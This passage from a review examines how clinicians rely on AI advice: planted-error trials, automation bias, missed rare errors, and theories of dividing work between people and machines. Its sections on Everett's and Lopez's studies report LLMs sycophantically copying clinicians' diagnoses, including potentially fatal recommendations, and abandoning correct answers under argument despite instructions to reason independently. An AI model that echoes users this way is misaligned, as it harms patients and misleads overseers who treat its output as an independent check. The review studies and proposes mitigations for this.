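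Physicians given the unaltered LLM recommendations averaged 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those given the flawed set averaged 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval in the preprint 8.3 to 19.7). The physicians' first choice of diagnosis was right in 90.5% and 76.1% of cases respectively. These averages appear to cover all six cases, although only three contained errors. If the two groups did equally well on the other three, the planted errors lowered scores by about 28 points on the cases that contained them. According to NEJM Clinician, only about 70% of the physicians in each group consulted the LLM, so the loss may have been larger among those who read a wrong recommendation.

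Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu replied that any inaccurate information has this effect. The objection is fair, since a doctor would presumably also do worse after reading a wrong laboratory result or hearing a colleague's mistaken opinion. The trial had no group that received the same errors from a human source, so it can't show that physicians defer to machines in particular. It also had no group that worked without an LLM, so it doesn't show whether a flawed LLM is worse than none. The source of the error makes no difference to the patient, but it affects the choice of remedy. If wrong information misleads people whatever its source, warning staff about machines will probably achieve less than reducing the number of errors that reach staff.

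The result seems to conflict with the seven studies in the previous section, in which clinicians rejected good advice far more often than they accepted bad advice. Timing probably explains part of the difference. The clinicians in those studies had committed to a diagnosis before they saw the AI output, so they had an answer to defend, whereas the physicians in Qazi's study could consult GPT-4o from the start.

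Clinicians' own predictions fit the seven studies better. The review *Translating AI to the Bedside with Physician Buy-In* found 18 studies in which 64% to 86% of respondents agreed that physicians who disagreed with an AI system would follow their own judgement or ask a senior colleague. But physicians can disagree with an AI system only if they have formed their own view, and the survey answers don't cover those who have not.

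### Measuring appropriate reliance

Campagner and colleagues compared the clinician's first answer, the AI output and the final decision. Each can be right or wrong, which gives eight patterns that Cabitza and colleagues use to score appropriate reliance.

| First answer | AI output | Final decision | What happened | Counts as appropriate reliance? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Right | Clinician accepted good advice | Yes |
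| Right | Wrong | Right | Clinician resisted bad advice | Yes |
| Wrong | Wrong | Right | Clinician escaped a shared error | Yes |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Clinician rejected good advice | No |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Clinician followed bad advice | No |
| Right | Right | Wrong | Clinician abandoned a shared right answer | No |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Both stayed wrong | Only if the clinician became less confident |
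| Right | Right | Right | Both stayed right | Only if the clinician became more confident |

The appropriate reliance score is the share of decisions that count as appropriate reliance. Across six diagnostic studies, Cabitza and colleagues obtained a pooled score of 0.28 (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 0.33), which they class as poor. All six are among the seven studies that Campagner and colleagues analysed, so the low score isn't independent evidence that clinicians reject too much good advice.

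The score of 0.28 also understates how well the clinicians did. When the clinician and the AI system are both right, the decision counts towards the score only if the clinician becomes more confident, which is impossible for a clinician who has already chosen the top of the six-point confidence scale. In the spinal fracture study, for example, the score was 0.39, which Cabitza and colleagues class as only fair, but when the orthopaedists and the AI system disagreed, the orthopaedists made the right choice in 83 of 97 decisions (86%).

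Disagreements between clinicians and AI systems are easier to interpret using two separate rates, one for how often clinicians accept the AI output when it is right and one for how often they resist it when it is wrong. In the four studies where the AI system outperformed the clinician-AI pair, these rates were 34% and 86%. Averaging them would hide the problem. A simple measure of trust would also hide it, because greater trust would probably raise the first rate and lower the second.

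Both methods require the clinician to give a first answer before seeing the AI output, so they can't be used where the software's marks appear as soon as the image opens. Automation bias also seems most likely in these settings. To study it there, researchers have to compare groups of clinicians who receive correct advice, incorrect advice or none.

### Why people miss rare errors

Checking an AI system mostly means looking for rare errors. If the software is right about 98 X-rays in 100, a radiologist who checks them all has only two to correct. People are bad at this kind of search. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* describes a laboratory experiment in which people missed 7% of targets when a target appeared 50% of the time, 16% when it appeared 10% of the time, and 30% when it appeared 1% of the time.

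*If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It* (Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe, 2013) found a similar effect among specialists. Over nine months, the researchers slipped 100 mammograms, 50 of which showed cancer, into the normal screening work of 14 radiologists. They added them slowly enough that only about 1% of the mammograms the radiologists read showed cancer. Six of the radiologists later read the same 100 mammograms in one laboratory session, where half of the images showed cancer. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in the clinic and 12% in the laboratory. Poor images can't explain the difference, because of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic, all six laboratory readers found the same seven, and at least one of them found each of the other eight.

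The usual explanation is that people change their threshold. When nearly everything is normal, they want stronger evidence before calling something abnormal, and they stop looking sooner. This is usually sensible, because most apparent sightings of something very rare are mistakes. If so, false alarms should fall as misses rise. They fell from 27% in the laboratory to 20% in the clinic, though this difference could be due to chance. The two settings also differed in other ways. For example, the radiologists knew that nobody's treatment depended on the laboratory readings. This would probably make them less careful in the laboratory, yet they missed fewer cancers there.

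Adding more people does not necessarily help. In *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026), people who labelled images missed more targets as the targets became rarer. Combining several people's judgements usually reduced errors but did not remove this pattern, because rarity had biased everyone in the same direction. When only 10% of the images contained targets, combining judgements could even increase the misses. In one experiment, individuals already missed more than half of the targets, so the majority usually missed them too. If three people each miss 60% of targets independently and the majority decides, the group misses about 65%.

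These experiments varied how often a disease or target appeared, but not how often an AI system was wrong, so their figures can't be applied directly to clinicians who check software. In cancer screening, both the disease and the software's failures to detect it are rare. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* puts the number of cancers at three or four per 1,000 women screened in North America. Cancers that the software misses are rarer still, and they reach the radiologist unmarked.

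A trial that plants errors in half of its cases therefore creates unusual conditions. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an AI system is wrong in 50 of 100 trial cases and the clinicians, who soon become suspicious, catch 80% of the errors, so ten get through. In everyday work the same system is wrong in two cases out of 100, and the clinicians, who have come to trust it, catch only half of the errors, so one gets through. In this example, the trial greatly overstates the total harm but understates the chance that any particular error will reach a patient (20% in the trial and 50% in practice). The 14-point loss of accuracy in Qazi's trial is best read as evidence of what errors can do when they occur, not as an estimate of how much accuracy a hospital would lose by adopting GPT-4o.

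In the review of records from ordinary practice at Kenyan clinics, more than half of the harmful LLM recommendations ended up in the clinicians' final notes, although some clinicians might have written the same thing without the LLM. A direct test would be to plant the same errors at several rates and count how many the clinicians catch at each rate.

### Why experience may not correct misplaced trust

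*Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) tested whether physicians notice that an AI system is unreliable when they see what happens to their patients. It reports two online experiments with 223 physicians in total. Each physician saw 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease, one at a time, and decided whether to give each one an unproven drug. The screen then showed whether the patient had recovered. The physicians read that an AI system had classified half of the patients as highly sensitive to the drug and half as having low sensitivity. In fact, the drug worked equally well, or equally badly, in both groups.

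| | Experiment 1 (105 physicians) | Experiment 2 (118 physicians) |
|---|---|---|
| Patients who recovered with the drug | 70% | 70% |
| Patients who recovered without it | 20% | 70% |
| "High sensitivity" patients treated | 89% | 78% |
| "Low sensitivity" patients treated | 56% | 37% |
| Drug's rated effectiveness for "high sensitivity" patients (0 to 100) | 69.5 | 67.6 |
| Drug's rated effectiveness for "low sensitivity" patients (0 to 100) | 51.0 | 47.2 |
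| Correct rating for both groups | 50 | 0 |

In the first experiment, the drug worked, but the labels led physicians to withhold it. On average they left about 13 of the 30 "low sensitivity" patients untreated, and six or seven fewer patients recovered as a result. In the second, the drug did nothing, but the physicians still rated it as moderately effective and gave it more often to the patients with the favourable label.

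The physicians' decisions helped to conceal the error. In the first experiment, they treated far more of the "high sensitivity" patients, so about 65% of that group would have recovered, compared with 48% of the others. Those two rates alone would have made the labels look right. The correct comparison is between treated and untreated patients with the same label, but the average physician left only three of the 30 "high sensitivity" patients untreated, which is far too few. A real clinician has even less useful evidence, because outcomes may take months to appear and other illnesses and treatments also affect them.

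In the first experiment, neither the physicians' general attitude to AI nor how reliable they thought this system was significantly affected how often they gave the drug. A hospital that surveys staff about their trust in a system may therefore learn little about how closely they follow it.

Vinas and colleagues acknowledge that the physicians may have behaved reasonably. They knew nothing about the disease, had no reason to think the system was untested, and usually work with classifications that experts have validated. This is a good defence of how they treated the first few patients, but a weaker one of the ratings they gave after seeing 60 outcomes. The investigators recruited them through an online survey platform, so their profession was self-reported. As with Qazi's trial, the effect may have little to do with AI. The same team had earlier found the same pattern among members of the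 public, in experiments that did not attribute the labels to an AI system.

### When the AI system repeats the clinician

Everett and colleagues tested whether the physician or the AI system should give an opinion first. They randomly assigned 70 US physicians to one of two ways of working with a customised version of GPT-4. One group could see the AI system's analysis of a written case from the outset. The other group answered first, using ordinary references, then pasted the case and their answers into the system and could then revise their answers. In both groups, the system could show where it and the physician agreed or disagreed, and the physician could discuss the case with it. The graders did not know who or what had produced each answer.

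| Who answered | Mean score |
|---|---|
| Physicians with ordinary references only | 75% |
| Physicians who answered first, then saw the AI output | 82% |
| Physicians who saw the AI output first | 85% |
| AI system alone | 87% |

The abstract's 90% for the AI system alone is a rounded median (89.5%); the mean of 87% is the figure to compare with the other rows. The AI system's lead over the physicians who used it was not statistically significant. The 3.0-point difference between the two orders was not significant either (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 7.6), but the trial was designed to detect only differences of about 10 points or more. On the final diagnosis and the next steps, the parts that most affect a patient's care, physicians who saw the AI output first scored 8.9 points higher (1.1 to 16).

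Among the physicians who answered first, the score for the diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases (36%) after they saw the AI output and fell in 12 (8%). Eleven of the 12 scores fell by one point out of four, and the other fell by two. The AI output in this trial contained no planted errors, so the 8% gives some idea of the harm that an AI system's ordinary output can do, at least on written cases.

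Everett and colleagues had instructed the system to analyse each case independently before considering the physician's answers, but the transcripts suggest that it did not always do so. They compared the system's "independent" diagnoses with the three a physician had proposed, using 29 cases in which the system had received the physician's answers and 29 in which it had not, all drawn from two of the six written cases. The system's list contained all three of the physician's diagnoses in 48% of cases when it had received the answers and 3% when it had not. For the next steps, the figures were 52% and 24%. The sample is small, and the investigators thought of the comparison only after seeing the transcripts, but chance is unlikely to explain a difference of 14 cases to one in the diagnoses.

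This is anchoring by the AI system. It resembles sycophancy, the tendency of LLMs to agree with their users, which researchers have linked to training that rewards answers people like. It is harder to spot than flattery because the system presents the clinician's own ideas as a separate analysis. In both groups, at least 96% of the physicians said the system's recommendations had increased their confidence in their own list of diagnoses. For many of those who answered first, the recommendations partly repeated their own ideas, so they risked the double counting that Amin and colleagues describe.

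Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, tested how a clinician's opinion affected 21 versions of eight LLMs, using 61 published hospital cases. Each model analysed a case alone, then again with the opinion attached and an instruction to do its own analysis. Some opinions came from experts and included the right diagnosis, while others left it out and recommended unhelpful or dangerous next steps.

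When the expert's opinion was attached, the share of model answers containing at least three of the expert's diagnoses rose from 65.8% to 93.5%. The right diagnosis appeared in the models' lists 20.4 percentage points more often on average, but a model could achieve this by copying the expert's list. The misleading opinion made the right diagnosis appear 5.4 points less often on average, but the effect varied widely between models. The drop was 29.8 points for GPT-4o, while the two versions of Gemini 3 Pro were practically unaffected. Expert reviewers had judged some of the recommendations potentially fatal. Over 20 attempts at each case, GPT-4o repeated 78% of these at least once, and the more resistant Gemini version repeated 11%. Newer models have since appeared, so the ranking is less useful than the finding that models differ so much.

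Lopez and colleagues also presented the models with clinicians' arguments after the models had chosen a diagnosis. GPT-4o switched every time when it was wrong and the argument favoured the right diagnosis, and 97% of the time when it was right and the argument favoured a plausible wrong one. A doctor who persuades GPT-4o to switch has therefore learned almost nothing about who is right. The versions of GPT-5 that reason at length before answering switched in about 27% of cases when the clinician was right and 6% when the clinician was wrong. Because they switched roughly four times as often when the clinician was right, their agreement is some evidence for the clinician's diagnosis, but they also kept their wrong diagnosis in most cases where the clinician argued for the right one.

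### What an independent second opinion requires

A second opinion is independent only if the clinician and the LLM each give a diagnosis before seeing the other's. The LLM should receive the case in a new session without the clinician's diagnosis, and the clinician should record a diagnosis without seeing the LLM's. The software should then display the two side by side. Telling the LLM to disregard the clinician's opinion is not enough, since Everett and colleagues did this and the system still repeated the clinician's opinion.

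A clinician's thinking can reach the LLM through the record. A doctor who suspects pneumonia asks about the cough, orders a chest X-ray and may never write down that the patient's ankles are swollen. An LLM that works only from this note has only the facts the doctor thought relevant to pneumonia. It would be more independent if it could also use older records or ask the patient its own questions. Asking the same LLM several times does not add an independent opinion, because every answer depends on the same training and the same note.

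Studies disagree about whether the clinician or the AI system should answer first, partly because the first answer can anchor whichever of them goes second. In Everett and colleagues' trial, when physicians answered first, their answers influenced the AI system's second opinion. The trial therefore did not cleanly compare giving physicians the same independent opinion early and late. Older software that analyses only an image cannot be anchored in this way, because it never receives the clinician's opinion.

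The effect of anchoring also depends on the AI system's accuracy. If the system is right more often than the clinicians, as it was in that trial, anchoring on it will tend to raise their average score even though it leads them to repeat some of its errors. Anchoring on a weaker system would lower the score. Anchoring on a more accurate system may also explain why clinicians gained more in Liu and colleagues' analysis when they saw the case and the AI output together. Lopez and colleagues recommend that clinicians obtain a model's diagnoses before entering their own if the model readily conforms to their views. If the model rarely changes its answer, they recommend treating that answer as a distinct second opinion and not expecting much from challenging it.

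The AI system should analyse the case before it receives the clinician's opinion, because letting it copy that opinion gains nothing. Whether the clinician should see the system's answer straight away depends on what the clinic wants. Showing it early may save time and, if the system is good, may improve the average decision. Withholding it until the clinician has answered keeps the clinician's judgement as an independent check on the system's errors, which matters most when a single error could be fatal.

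### Training, explanations and nudges

The physicians in Qazi's trial had completed 20 hours of training and still did much worse with flawed advice. This shows that a general course is not a sufficient safeguard, though the training may have helped, since there was no untrained group for comparison. *Do as AI say*, an older study of diagnostic advice, suggests more specific training, in which clinicians practise on cases selected to demonstrate a system's strengths and weaknesses, but it leaves open how this should work. The experiments by Vinas and colleagues suggest that clinicians need to see cases in which following the system and ignoring it lead to different results, because their ordinary experience may not include enough of them.

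Clinicians may need to practise catching rare errors during work as well as before it. Evans and colleagues note that a hospital could routinely slip cases with known answers into the queue, as they did for their study, and measure how many the staff miss. They also mention laboratory evidence that a burst of images with many targets can counteract people's tendency to miss rare targets in the search that follows. Either method could be adapted to AI errors by including cases that the software is known to get wrong. The wording of the software's output also matters. *The message matters* reports experiments in which changing a detection system's yes-or-no recommendations affected how well people found rare cancers.

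The evidence that explanations protect clinicians from AI errors is weaker than their popularity suggests. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* reports a 2023 study in *JAMA* in which clinicians from 13 US states judged why hospital patients had acute respiratory failure. Without AI, their accuracy was 73%. A standard model raised this to 75.9%, or to 77.4% if it also showed an explanation based on the X-ray. A systematically biased model lowered it to 61.7%, and adding explanations raised it only to 63.9%, an improvement that was not statistically significant. An effective safeguard would have helped much more when the model was wrong than when it was right, but the explanations made little difference in either case.

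The study predates clinical use of LLMs, whose explanations are written arguments that a clinician can question. Such explanations might make errors easier to find, but they might also make a wrong answer more convincing. An explanation helps only if it contains something the clinician can check against the patient, such as a temperature. In Everett and colleagues' trial, the AI system's output stated that a patient had a fever, and a physician corrected this after checking the recorded temperature of 99.6 °F (37.6 °C).

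In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a preprint from June, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested a nudge, a prompt meant to influence a decision without restricting it. They gave 72 physicians with AI training six written cases and optional recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the recommendations contained planted errors. Half of the physicians also received the nudge, which showed ChatGPT's accuracy on benchmarks, along with an accuracy rating and a coloured traffic light for each recommendation. Each rating was the average of ratings from three LLMs from different families. Physicians with the nudge scored 7.6 percentage points higher than those without it (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

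This is encouraging, and it makes sense that a warning about a particular recommendation works better than a general reminder to be careful, but the result probably overstates what hospitals could expect. The traffic light directed physicians' attention and also gave them the verdict of three other LLMs on whether the advice was right. The investigators had written the errors themselves, so the other LLMs weren't especially likely to make the same ones. When ChatGPT makes its own mistake, LLMs with similar training may repeat it and show a green light, which could make the physician more confident in a wrong answer. The trial also tested both parts of the nudge together, so it can't show which helped. The next test should use errors that LLMs have made unprompted, at the rate they normally occur.

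Changes to the AI system can also make it less likely to repeat a clinician's errors. Lopez and colleagues found that adding a statement of uncertainty to the clinician's opinion, such as "I am not confident in my reasoning", made three LLMs less likely to adopt its errors and preserved the benefit of good opinions. They also ran each case 20 times and kept only the recommendations that appeared in more than half of the answers. Averaged across all the models, this filter cut the share of potentially fatal recommendations that the models repeated from 32.1% to 5.3%, while keeping 73.1% of the helpful ones. It was least effective for the models most prone to repeating errors. GPT-4o repeated 29.6% of the potentially fatal recommendations in more than half of its answers, so the filter did not remove them.

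## How should work be divided between people and machines?

The mistakes that clinicians make with AI systems depend partly on the job they are given. A doctor who has to write down a diagnosis before seeing the system's answer works differently from one who only approves that answer. Engineers and psychologists have studied such choices since the 1950s as function allocation, which means deciding in advance how to divide a task between people and machines. Their main theories grew out of aviation and industrial plants and give conflicting advice.

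An invented case illustrates the conflicts. A man with diabetes is in hospital after an operation. Before each meal, a nurse measures his blood glucose and an AI system recommends a dose of insulin, the hormone that lowers it. Too much insulin can make him lose consciousness. This evening the system recommends 8 units, of which 6 cover the meal on his record and 2 bring down a high reading. But the man has been vomiting and won't eat. The nurse knows this, but it isn't in his record.

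### Fitts's list

In 1951 the psychologist Paul Fitts edited a report on the future of air traffic control, which compared people with the machines of the day in 11 respects.

| People do better at | Machines do better at |
|---|---|
| Detecting faint sights and sounds | Responding quickly and applying force smoothly and precisely |
| Recognising patterns of light or sound | Repeating routine tasks |
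| Improvising and using flexible procedures | Storing information briefly, then erasing it completely |
| Storing a great deal for a long time and recalling what is relevant | Reasoning deductively, including calculation |
| Reasoning inductively | Doing many different things at once |
| Exercising judgement | |

On a literal reading of the list, designers should automate whatever a machine does better and leave the rest to people. On the ward, the software would calculate the dose and the nurse would judge whether the patient should have it. That division works tonight only if the nurse realises that 6 of the 8 units are for a meal, and the list gives designers no reason to make sure of that.

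Several entries are also out of date, since software now recognises patterns in X-rays and stores far more than anyone can remember. Fitts and his colleagues warned that they couldn't foresee what machines would one day do. A more basic objection, raised in the 1960s, is that comparing a person with a machine requires describing the person's skill in a machine's terms, and engineers can probably automate any skill described that precisely. Taken to its conclusion, the method leaves no work for people. It also assigns each function to either a person or a machine, although a nurse and a computer can both work on the same dose.

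### Levels of automation

In a 1978 report on remotely controlled undersea vehicles, Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank replaced the choice between person and machine with a scale of ten levels. The table applies the scale to the insulin system, using the version that later writers usually give.

| Level | What happens |
|---|---|
| 1 | The nurse works out and gives the dose without help |
| 2 | The software lists all the options |
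| 3 | The software narrows them to a few |
| 4 | The software recommends one dose |
| 5 | The software gives that dose through a pump if the nurse approves |
| 6 | The software gives it unless the nurse vetoes it within a set time |
| 7 | The software gives it, then informs the nurse |
| 8 | The software gives it and informs the nurse only on request |
| 9 | The software gives it and determines whether to inform the nurse |
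| 10 | The software decides and acts without regard to the nurse |

On this scale, sign-off is level 5. If the nurse is busy with someone else, at level 5 the man gets no insulin until the nurse returns, while at level 6 the pump gives him 8 units. Level 6 would probably serve him better on most evenings, but tonight those 8 units could kill him.

However, a single number for a system's level of automation can hide differences between its tasks. For example, a system might measure glucose every five minutes by itself but leave the insulin dose entirely to the nurse. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) sets a separate level for each of four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, deciding what to do, and doing it. Designers should choose the levels mainly by their effects on the people involved, such as their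 workload and awareness of the situation, and then by how reliable the system is and how serious a mistake would be. For insulin, this suggests automating the glucose readings and forecasts, having the system recommend a dose, and leaving the injection to a nurse, because insulin cannot be removed once it has been injected.

The four functions are harder to separate on a ward than in theory. If the nurse sees only a forecast of the man's glucose after dinner, that forecast largely determines the nurse's decision, and tonight's forecast wrongly assumes he will eat. The dose would then be wrong even if each function were automated to a sensible level. Researchers who study control rooms have also complained that models that divide work into functions like these often fail to predict what operators do in complex plants.

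The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman puts automation and human control on two separate axes, whereas both versions of the scale can suggest that more automation must mean less control. He wants designers to aim for high levels of automation and control, as Tong (2026) explains in *From Augmentation to Symbiosis*. A digital camera, for example, automates a great deal, but the photographer still controls the picture. An insulin pump could likewise adjust the dose every few minutes and let the nurse cap or stop it at any time, though a stop button gives the nurse control only if they notice when to press it.

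### Bainbridge's ironies

Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, had already explained why that person might not notice, or might not know what to do next. Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, was writing mainly about industrial plants, with some examples from aircraft cockpits. Her argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the others to people. The leftovers can be an arbitrary collection that nobody has thought of as a job.
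2. Two of the leftovers are watching the automation and taking over when it fails.
3. People are bad at watching when little happens. Even highly motivated people can't keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour.
4. Attention isn't enough anyway. A computer can weigh more factors, and faster, than a person can check. If designers brought it in because human judgement wasn't good enough, it is hard to see why human judgement should settle a disagreement.
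5. Taking over is harder than ordinary work, because by then something has usually gone wrong. The person needs more skill than usual.
6. Skill needs practice. Physical skills fade without use, people struggle to recall knowledge they rarely need, and they acquire that knowledge only by acting on it and seeing the results.
7. Someone who hasn't been in control also lacks an up-to-date picture of the situation. Manual operators sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to build one.

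Automation therefore takes work away from people but leaves them with tasks they could do well only if they had kept doing that work. Bainbridge concludes that the most successful systems, which rarely need anyone to step in, may need the greatest investment in training. She also reports a concern that the first operators of automated plants relied on skills they had gained from years of manual control, and that their successors would never have those skills.

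A nurse who has accepted recommended doses for a year is in a similar position. When the software fails, the patient's glucose is likely to be behaving unusually, and the nurse has to work out a dose without recent practice. Automation can also hide a problem as it develops. For example, an infection usually raises a person's insulin needs. If the software increases the dose a little each day, the glucose stays normal and the nurse sees good readings until the software can no longer compensate. Bainbridge's advice that automatic systems should fail in an obvious way implies that the screen should show the rising doses as well as the glucose.

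She also suggests giving operators a short period of hands-on control in every shift, or practice on a simulator. She warns against keeping operators alert by making the computer fail more often, because they will stop trusting it. The same warning may also apply to slipping known AI errors into clinicians' work. A hospital could reduce the problem by telling staff that it plants test cases and revealing each one straight after they respond, so that staff don't count the planted errors against the software.

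The argument is weaker where people can stop the process with little harm, and Bainbridge accepts that automatic shutdown is then the simplest answer. Insulin delivery is an intermediate case. A pump can usually stop for a short while without harm, which gives the nurse time to think, but a person with type 1 diabetes can become dangerously ill within hours without any insulin. The argument also assumes that people get no practice elsewhere. A nurse who still calculates doses for other patients may stay competent, and researchers can measure how quickly clinicians lose skills.

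### Designing how the partners depend on each other

Bainbridge objected that lists like Fitts's leave out how people and computers work together. Dekker and Woods (2002), in *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra?*, went further and rejected the whole method. MABA-MABA stands for "men are better at, machines are better at". The method treats automation as substitution, in which a machine takes over one part of the work and the rest stays the same. Dekker and Woods argue that automation transforms what people do and forces them to adapt their skills and routines.

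Before the insulin software arrived, the nurse measured a patient's glucose, asked what he had eaten and worked out a dose. The software now calculates the dose, but the nurse has new tasks. She has to keep the meal record accurate, because the dose depends on it, spot doubtful recommendations, and explain to a doctor why she overruled one. She also has one less reason to ask the patient what he has eaten, so she could miss that he is vomiting.

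Dekker and Woods want designers to work on how people and machines can get along together. Erik Hollnagel and David Woods developed this approach in their work on the joint cognitive system, which treats people and machines as one system that perceives, decides and acts. On the ward, designers would test whether the nurse and the software together keep the man's glucose safe when something unexpected happens, and would focus on how each depends on the other. Klein, Feltovich and colleagues (2004) argue in *Common Ground and Coordination in Joint Activity* that participants in joint work must be able to predict one another's attitudes and actions. The insulin screen might therefore show "6 units for dinner, 2 for the high reading", and let the nurse enter "not eating" and get a new recommendation at once. This would help the man more tonight than moving the system up or down a level.

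Greengrass (2026), in *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support*, applies the same approach to medicine, treating the clinician and the AI system as one unit to design and evaluate. As an example of how the human work might change, Greengrass suggests that a clinician used to step-by-step prompts may keep reasoning one step at a time when the prompts are gone, instead of planning ahead. The paper also adopts useful requirements from earlier work: clinicians should be able to detect and correct a wrong output, and a wrong suggestion should not trigger a serious action by itself. An insulin pump at level 6 would fail the last requirement. The framework is a proposal that still needs testing.

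One fair criticism of the joint cognitive systems approach is that it doesn't tell an engineer what to build. Someone has to decide whether the pump or the nurse gives the insulin, and advice to make them work well together doesn't settle it. De Winter and Dodou (2011), in *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation*, defend the list partly on this ground. They argue that it captures the main reason people automate anything, which is that the machine does it better, whereas theories of partnership give no explicit answer about whether to automate a function and are hard to prove wrong.

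The two sides also disagree less than the argument suggests. Two years before Dekker and Woods, Parasuraman and colleagues had written that automation changes human activity and doesn't merely replace it. *Requirements for Effective Function Allocation* keeps the idea of allocation but adds the coordination work that dividing tasks creates. Each person or machine must be able to handle its whole share, including that coordination. For the insulin system, a hospital would count the time nurses spend updating meal records before claiming that the software saves them time.

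### Where the advice conflicts

Suppose a hospital finds that the software chooses better doses than its nurses on ordinary days. Fitts's reasoning implies that the nurses should stop calculating doses. Bainbridge's implies that they should keep calculating some, even though a few patients may then get a slightly worse dose. Under the four-function model, the hospital could automate the choice of dose but keep a nurse in charge of giving it, as long as an overdose could do serious harm and the software sometimes makes mistakes. Someone using the joint cognitive systems approach would first watch how the nurses find out about missed meals.

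The nurse can partly resolve the conflict between Fitts and Bainbridge by working out a dose before seeing the software's recommendation. The nurse then compares the two and gives the software's dose unless there is a reason not to. This gives the nurse practice and the patient the better dose. A large difference between the doses is also a warning that one of the calculations has left something out. The comparison takes extra time at every meal, so a busy ward might do it for one patient in ten.

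The theories also make different predictions, though some need to be slightly more precise before evidence can count against them. In particular, the levels of automation are mainly a way to describe systems, and the table gives a prediction that designers often read into them.

| Theory | Prediction | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Fitts's list | The best results come from giving each function to whichever side does it better alone | A division that follows individual strengths but does worse than another division |
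| Levels of automation | People's workload and control both fall as the level rises | A higher level that leaves people with the same workload or more, or with just as much control |
| Four functions | The effect on people depends on which function designers automate | The same effect whichever function they automate |
| Ironies of automation | Without practice, people get worse at taking over as automation takes on more | People who have only monitored for years but take over as well as those in regular practice |
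| Joint cognitive system | With the same division of tasks, results improve when the partners can predict and redirect each other | Better coordination that makes no difference to results |

### Does more autonomy mean less work for people?

The older studies that Bainbridge reviewed give mixed support to the hope, common in hospitals, that a more autonomous system will leave staff with less to do. In one, computer help made performance worse because the operators still made the decisions themselves and also had to check the computer. In another, people controlled a single simple process better by hand but did better with an autopilot in a busy cockpit simulator.

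*Clinician-AI Collaboration in Endovascular Neurointerventions* (Fischer, Robertshaw and colleagues, 2026) tested the assumption on part of a stroke treatment. Doctors can remove a clot from the brain by passing instruments through the arteries, usually from the groin. They guide a thin wire from outside the body by turning, pushing or pulling it. In the experiment, 13 people used live X-ray images to try to steer such a wire into one of two neck arteries in a 3D-printed model of one patient's blood vessels. Ten were specialists in these procedures, one was a trainee in general interventional radiology and two were medical students. Each attempt had a limit of four minutes. The AI system also made 200 attempts without human involvement.

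| Mode | Who turns the wire | Who pushes or pulls it | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual | Participant, by hand | Participant, by hand | 100% |
| Direct robot control | Participant, through the robot | Participant, through the robot | 95% |
| AI advice | Participant, with on-screen guidance | Participant, with on-screen guidance | 92–97% |
| AI translation | Participant | AI system | 38% |
| AI rotation | AI system | Participant | 92–97% |
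| Full copilot, preset section | AI system for a fixed part of the route | AI system for a fixed part of the route | 92% |
| Full copilot, participant's choice | AI system while the participant holds a button | AI system while the participant holds a button | 97% |
| Full autonomy | AI system | AI system | 23% |

The 11 clinicians' workload ratings didn't fall steadily as the AI system did more. Average ratings for effort (3.7 out of 5) and frustration (3.0) were highest when the system pushed the wire and the clinicians turned it. When the system turned the wire and the clinicians pushed it, ratings tended to be lower than for direct robot control. The full copilot modes had the lowest ratings overall. However, no difference between two individual modes was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons, so these results don't establish a ranking of the modes by workload.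 The clinicians didn't rate full autonomy because they took no part in it. In a real procedure, a doctor would have had to rescue about three in four of the autonomous attempts.

The clinicians did all the steering when they had AI advice, but they found the advice awkward to use. It averaged 53 out of 100 for usability, compared with 75 for direct robot control. The guidance changed quickly because the AI system makes many small back-and-forth movements before it advances. The clinicians had to follow it while steering and watching the X-ray. This resembles Bainbridge's example of operators who had to do the task and also check the computer.

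The most informative result is that AI translation failed in most attempts and AI rotation in very few. Both give the AI system one of the two movements, so they would rank about the same on a single scale of autonomy. Fischer and colleagues suggest that timing explains much of the difference. In AI translation, the AI system could push the wire forward before the participant had finished turning it, and the wire then got stuck in the wrong branch. When the AI system did the turning, the participant could wait for it to finish and could stop before a difficult junction.

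The participants also used the AI system selectively when they could activate it by holding down a button. They did so most often near the start, and sometimes after failing to pass a difficult branch themselves. They tended to take back control when the system chose the wrong artery. In this mode a person decides from moment to moment who does the work, whereas some algorithms decide case by case.

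Fischer and colleagues conclude that collaboration can make an imperfect AI system clinically usable, since several shared modes succeeded about four times as often as the AI system alone. But participants who steered the robot directly, without any AI, succeeded 95% of the time, so most of the success in the shared modes probably came from the people. The best shared mode reached 97%, but it was attempted only about 40 times, so the difference amounts to about one attempt. None of the shared modes was significantly faster than direct robot control. Steering by hand was the fastest, with a median of 29 seconds against 64 for direct robot control, and eight of the 11 clinicians ranked it first. It always came last in the session, so practice may have helped. Robots could still be worthwhile in hospitals without a specialist, because a specialist could operate the robot from elsewhere.

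The study used one patient's anatomy, without blood flow. Its AI system had trained only in simulation, where it succeeded 81% of the time, and a better system might change the ranking. The study also included only two students, too few to show whether AI would help beginners more than experts.

The failure of AI translation fits the joint cognitive system view, but it is also consistent with Fitts's idea that each task should go to whoever does it better. Several clinicians thought the AI system turned the wire better than they did, so it may be good at turning and bad at pushing. An experiment could separate the two explanations by making the AI system wait to push until the participant has finished turning. A rise in success from 38% to nearly the level of the other shared modes would point to poor coordination, while little change would suggest that pushing was the wrong task for the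 AI system.

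## Which cases should an AI system pass to a clinician?

In the stroke experiment, participants who could switch the AI system on and off chose from moment to moment when it should steer. Deferral replaces that choice with a rule, and the clinician may never see the cases that the AI system decides itself. The system then works at a high level of automation for some patients and a low level for others.

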